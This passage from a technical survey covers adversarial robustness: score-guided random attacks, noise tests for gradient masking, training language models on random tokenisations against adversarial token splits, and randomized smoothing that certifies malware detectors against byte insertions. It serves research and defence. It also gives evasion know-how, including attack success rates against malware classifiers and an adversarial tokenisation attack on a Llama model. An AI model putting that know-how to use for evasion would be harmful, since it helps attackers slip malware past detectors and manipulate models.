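Several strong attacks described as "random" use the model's score to decide which changes to keep or where to look next, not just when to stop. Their success is therefore not evidence for random insertion, which does not use the score to guide its changes.

*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) changes a square patch of an image at a random position and uses the model's scores to guide the search. On a large image data set, it needed 1.8 to 3 times fewer queries than the best earlier attack of its kind. It doesn't compute gradients, so gradient masking does not affect it, and it could beat gradient-based attacks on standard benchmarks.

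The search that Uesato and colleagues used against JPEG compression moves every pixel slightly up or down at random, runs the model on that image and on one with the opposite moves, and estimates the slope from the difference in output. Tokens do not allow such small moves, but a search can keep or reject whole tokens according to the score. In Rosenberg and colleagues' 2018 comparison, this more than tripled the one-at-a-time evasion rate.

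A gradient-free attack can still require knowledge of the network's weights. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (Croce, Rauber and Hein, 2019) describes an attack on networks that are linear within each of many small regions. The attack checks 400 or 500 regions, chosen partly at random, and solves for the smallest successful change to the input within each. In most of the paper's tests, it did at least as well as the best of three established attacks. It is a white-box attack because it uses the network's weights to work out the regions.

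Carlini and colleagues regard it as strong evidence of gradient masking when an attack without gradients outperforms a gradient attack. I expect few exceptions when the attack is blind random insertion, but Andriushchenko and colleagues' results suggest that a good search that uses feedback from the model can also outperform a gradient attack because the gradient attack was poorly suited to the model. If such a search wins only narrowly, a tester should try a better gradient attack before concluding that gradients are masked.

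For comparison, Uesato and colleagues tested a network trained on newly generated gradient attacks, which they had no prior reason to suspect of masking its gradients. The network kept 47% accuracy against the gradient attack and 51% against their search. For only 0.2% of images, the search succeeded and the gradient attack failed.

### Noise tests for defences that hide gradients

A noise test does not use gradients, so a defence cannot improve its score by hiding them. Ford and colleagues used noise tests to re-examine published image defences that other researchers had already broken. The defences included JPEG compression, reducing the number of colours, and resizing images at random. None improved accuracy on images with Gaussian noise, whereas training a network on noisy images did. Ford and colleagues conclude that a noise test would have alerted the designers to their mistake.

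This relies on the link, described earlier, between the error rate in noise and the distance to the nearest error. If a defence really moves the boundary away from an image, the same noise should cross it less often. The measurement is the noise level at which 1% of noisy copies cause an error. Estimating it takes little computation, because 1,000 copies at that level give about ten errors.

For the comparison to be useful, the tester needs the undefended model's result under the same noise, and the noise must be strong enough to cause errors in both models. The decision boundary must also be fairly flat over the distances involved. Ford and colleagues found a case where this last condition did not hold. A handwritten-digit network trained on gradient attacks had become more robust to small perturbations but was no better in noise, so a strict noise test would have rejected a defence that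 worked.

The test also gives only a rough idea of how much a defence improves robustness. Training on noise and training on gradient attacks each improved performance in noise and increased the distance to the nearest error. Noise training improved performance in noise more, while training on attacks increased the distance more.

### The same test on call traces

Ford and colleagues studied only images, and the assumptions behind their formula fit tokens poorly (see the section on what a low evasion rate shows). The 2019 malware results allow a rough check of the idea without the formula. All of the eleven defences except nearest neighbour caught more traces after random insertion than the undefended LSTM did, so those ten would have passed Ford and colleagues' test. Yet none of the eleven caught more than 39% of traces under the best adaptive attack.

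One reason may be that a malware detector can pass a noise test by flagging the noise. An image classifier can't pass this way, because noisy images of a panda and a bus still need different labels. A noise test on sequences therefore probably needs the control with benign inputs before anyone uses it to judge a defence.

### Training on random tokenisations

Random changes can also be part of the defence. Steger, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, trained language models on text split into tokens at random. A language model normally receives text split in one standard way, but the same text can be split in other ways. For example, "revolution" might be one token, or four: "re", "v", "ol" and "ution". An attacker who can supply tokens directly can look for a split that makes the model answer wrongly. This attack leaves the text itself unchanged,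 so it is a different threat from inserting tokens.

The researchers fine-tuned a Llama model with about a billion parameters on questions about the letters in words. Trained with the standard split, it answered 94% of the test questions correctly. Random splits at test time lowered its accuracy by 29.8 points, to about 64%. An adversarial search lowered it to 6.1%. The search started from one split and repeatedly moved to the nearby split that made a wrong answer most likely.

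Fine-tuning on splits drawn uniformly at random, with a fixed total number of cuts, kept accuracy under the adversarial search at 69.6%. This prevented most of the damage, though the attack still lowered accuracy by roughly 25 points. The fine-tuning did not noticeably reduce accuracy on normally split text, and it requires no extra computation when the model is in use.

An earlier method of sampling splits for training cuts a token in two, then one of the pieces, and so on. It cannot produce "re", "vol", "ution" if neither "revol" nor "volution" is in the vocabulary, so an attacker can use splits that never appeared in training. With a medium amount of splitting during training, the earlier method lost 0.5 points under random splits and the uniform method lost 0.6. The random test therefore did not distinguish them, but the uniform method did clearly better under the adversarial search.

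This result is more encouraging than the one from adversarial training on the LSTM, but it comes from multiple-choice questions. The search also examined only nearby splits at each step, so a stronger search might do more damage. Howe and colleagues got mixed results from training on random extra tokens, which is another reason not to assume that the benefit extends to insertion attacks.

### A vote among randomly thinned copies

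Randomised smoothing makes stronger use of randomness by building it into the finished classifier. The defender adds noise to many copies of an input, classifies each copy and takes a vote. Researchers developed the method mainly for images and used Gaussian noise, which makes little sense for tokens.

*RS-Del*, by Huang and colleagues, instead deletes each token of the input independently with probability *p*, runs an ordinary classifier on the rest, and repeats this many times. It then returns the label with more votes. Huang and colleagues also train the classifier on files with tokens deleted, because classifiers trained on complete inputs tend to perform badly under smoothing.

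The vote makes it possible to prove a limit on what an attacker can do. Let μ be the share of thinned copies of a malware file that the ordinary classifier labels malicious, and suppose an attacker inserts *k* tokens. The defence deletes all *k* of them with probability

$$\underbrace{p\times p\times\cdots\times p}_{k\text{ times}}=p^{k}.$$

When that happens, what remains is a random thinning of the original file, exactly as if the attacker had done nothing, and the chance of a malicious vote is μ. In the worst case, every copy that keeps even one inserted token gets a benign vote. The new malicious share μ′ therefore satisfies

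$$\mu'\ge p^{k}\mu .$$

The majority vote stays malicious after *k* insertions as long as *p*ᵏμ is above one half, where μ is the original malicious share of the vote. With *p* = 0.995 and *k* = 128, *p*ᵏ is about 0.526, so a file is still classified as malicious if μ was above about 0.95. If the vote was unanimous, the classification holds for up to 138 insertions.

The argument never mentions how the attacker chose the tokens or their positions. It covers random insertion, gradient attacks and attacks that nobody has invented yet, provided they stay within *k* insertions. (Huang and colleagues count edits from the altered file back to the original, so this case appears under "deletion" in their table of formulas.)

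Random sampling is adequate here, although it was inadequate for finding rare evasions, because the defender only needs to estimate the share μ. This share is an average, which a few thousand samples can estimate well, and the inequality then uses it to bound the worst case. Huang and colleagues use 1,000 thinned copies to choose the label and another 4,000 to put a lower limit on μ with 95% confidence. Checking every file within 128 byte edits would instead take more than 10³⁰⁸ runs of the classifier.

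### The certified radius and its cost

If the attacker may delete and replace bytes as well as insert them, the guarantee is a little weaker. The condition becomes μ − 1 + *p*ᵏ ≥ ½, so for 128 edits the malicious share must reach about 0.974 instead of 0.95. For these three kinds of edit, Huang and colleagues report the certified radius, the largest number of edits that provably cannot change a file's label. They tested the method on MalConv, the raw-byte network from the padding experiments, with two collections of Windows programs.

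| Data and deletion probability | Accuracy on unaltered files | Median certified radius | Median share of file size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public sources, no defence | 98.9% | – | – |
| Public sources, 97% | 97.4% | 22 bytes | 0.009% |
| Public sources, 99% | 98.1% | 68 bytes | 0.026% |
| Public sources, 99.5% | 96.5% | 137 bytes | 0.056% |
| Public sources, 99.9% | 83.7% | 688 bytes | 0.23% |
| VirusTotal, no defence | 98.9% | – | – |
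| VirusTotal, 97% | 92.1% | 22 bytes | 0.005% |
| VirusTotal, 99% | 86.9% | 68 bytes | 0.012% |

At 99.5% deletion on the public data, the classifier was both correct and provably robust to 128 edits on 91% of files. The median radius of 137 bytes is almost the maximum of 138, so the votes on a typical file were nearly unanimous.

Surprisingly, a classifier can work with one byte in 200. Huang and colleagues suggest that useful signals, such as file size or how often each byte occurs, may survive the deletion, or that files repeat the same signals in several places. Other data may be harder, since 99% deletion on VirusTotal gave a radius of 68 bytes but lowered accuracy by 12 points.

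A defender who cares mainly about malware can improve the guarantee by requiring fewer malicious votes to flag a file. If 5% of the votes are enough, a unanimous malicious vote withstands 597 edits, since 0.995⁵⁹⁷ is just over 0.05. The researchers made the underlying classifier stricter to keep false positives at 0.5%. The median radius rose from 137 to 578 bytes for malware and fell from 137 to 10 for benign files. This trade is sensible because attackers seldom want a harmless file flagged.

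### How far 128 bytes goes

A radius of 128 bytes has some practical value. When Huang and colleagues ran a set of hand-written detection rules on a sample of programs, 83% of the matches each depended on fewer than 128 bytes. An attacker could therefore evade most of those rules with changes of that size. The radius is also larger than the median size of two published attacks that alter only a file's header.

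The median figures imply a typical file of about 250,000 bytes, so a 50% insertion would add around 125,000 bytes, nearly 1,000 times the certified amount. The probability that the defence would delete all of them in a given copy is about 10⁻²⁷², so the guarantee would be worthless against an insertion that large.

More aggressive deletion does not solve this. To guarantee a majority after *k* insertions, *p* must be at least 2^(−1/*k*), even with a unanimous vote. For a file of *n* tokens, the average number of original tokens left in each copy is then at most about

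$$n(1-p)\approx\frac{n\ln 2}{k}.$$

For a 50% insertion, *k* is *n*/2 and the result is about 1.4 tokens, however long the file is. Flagging a file on 5% of the votes would raise this to about 6. A classifier might occasionally recognise malware from six scattered tokens, but this can't be relied on.

The same limit applies to the 2019 study's cap of 93 insertions, since each copy of a 140-call window would keep about one call. The fixed window is also a problem because insertions push calls out at the end, so the simple insertion argument no longer applies. Huang and colleagues mention recorded call sequences as a possible future use of their method, which would probably work better on a whole trace with only a few inserted calls.

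The vote may still help outside the certified radius, but it is not guaranteed to. Huang and colleagues ran several published attacks against a version with 97% deletion, whose certificates reach only 22 bytes. The table gives the success rates of the three largest attacks, first on the public data and then on the VirusTotal data.

| Attack | Median size | Undefended | With random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
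| Moves code, guided by gradients | 17.2 kilobytes | 73.8% / 94.1% | 56.7% / 74.5% |
| Overwrites unused bytes, guided by gradients | 34.7 kilobytes | 57.9% / 96.0% | 85.3% / 43.9% |
| Appends content from benign files | 2.10 megabytes | 99.2% / 76.2% | 54.1% / 100% |

The defended model did worse in two of the six comparisons. The researchers suspect that such large changes drown out the malicious part of the file.

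They had to work around the randomness to run the two gradient attacks, partly by replacing the hard vote with an average that has a usable derivative. Without that work, the defence would have looked much stronger. On the public data, only 2.9% of the altered files that the overwriting attack had made for the undefended model got past the defended one, whereas the attack aimed at the defended model succeeded on 85.3%.
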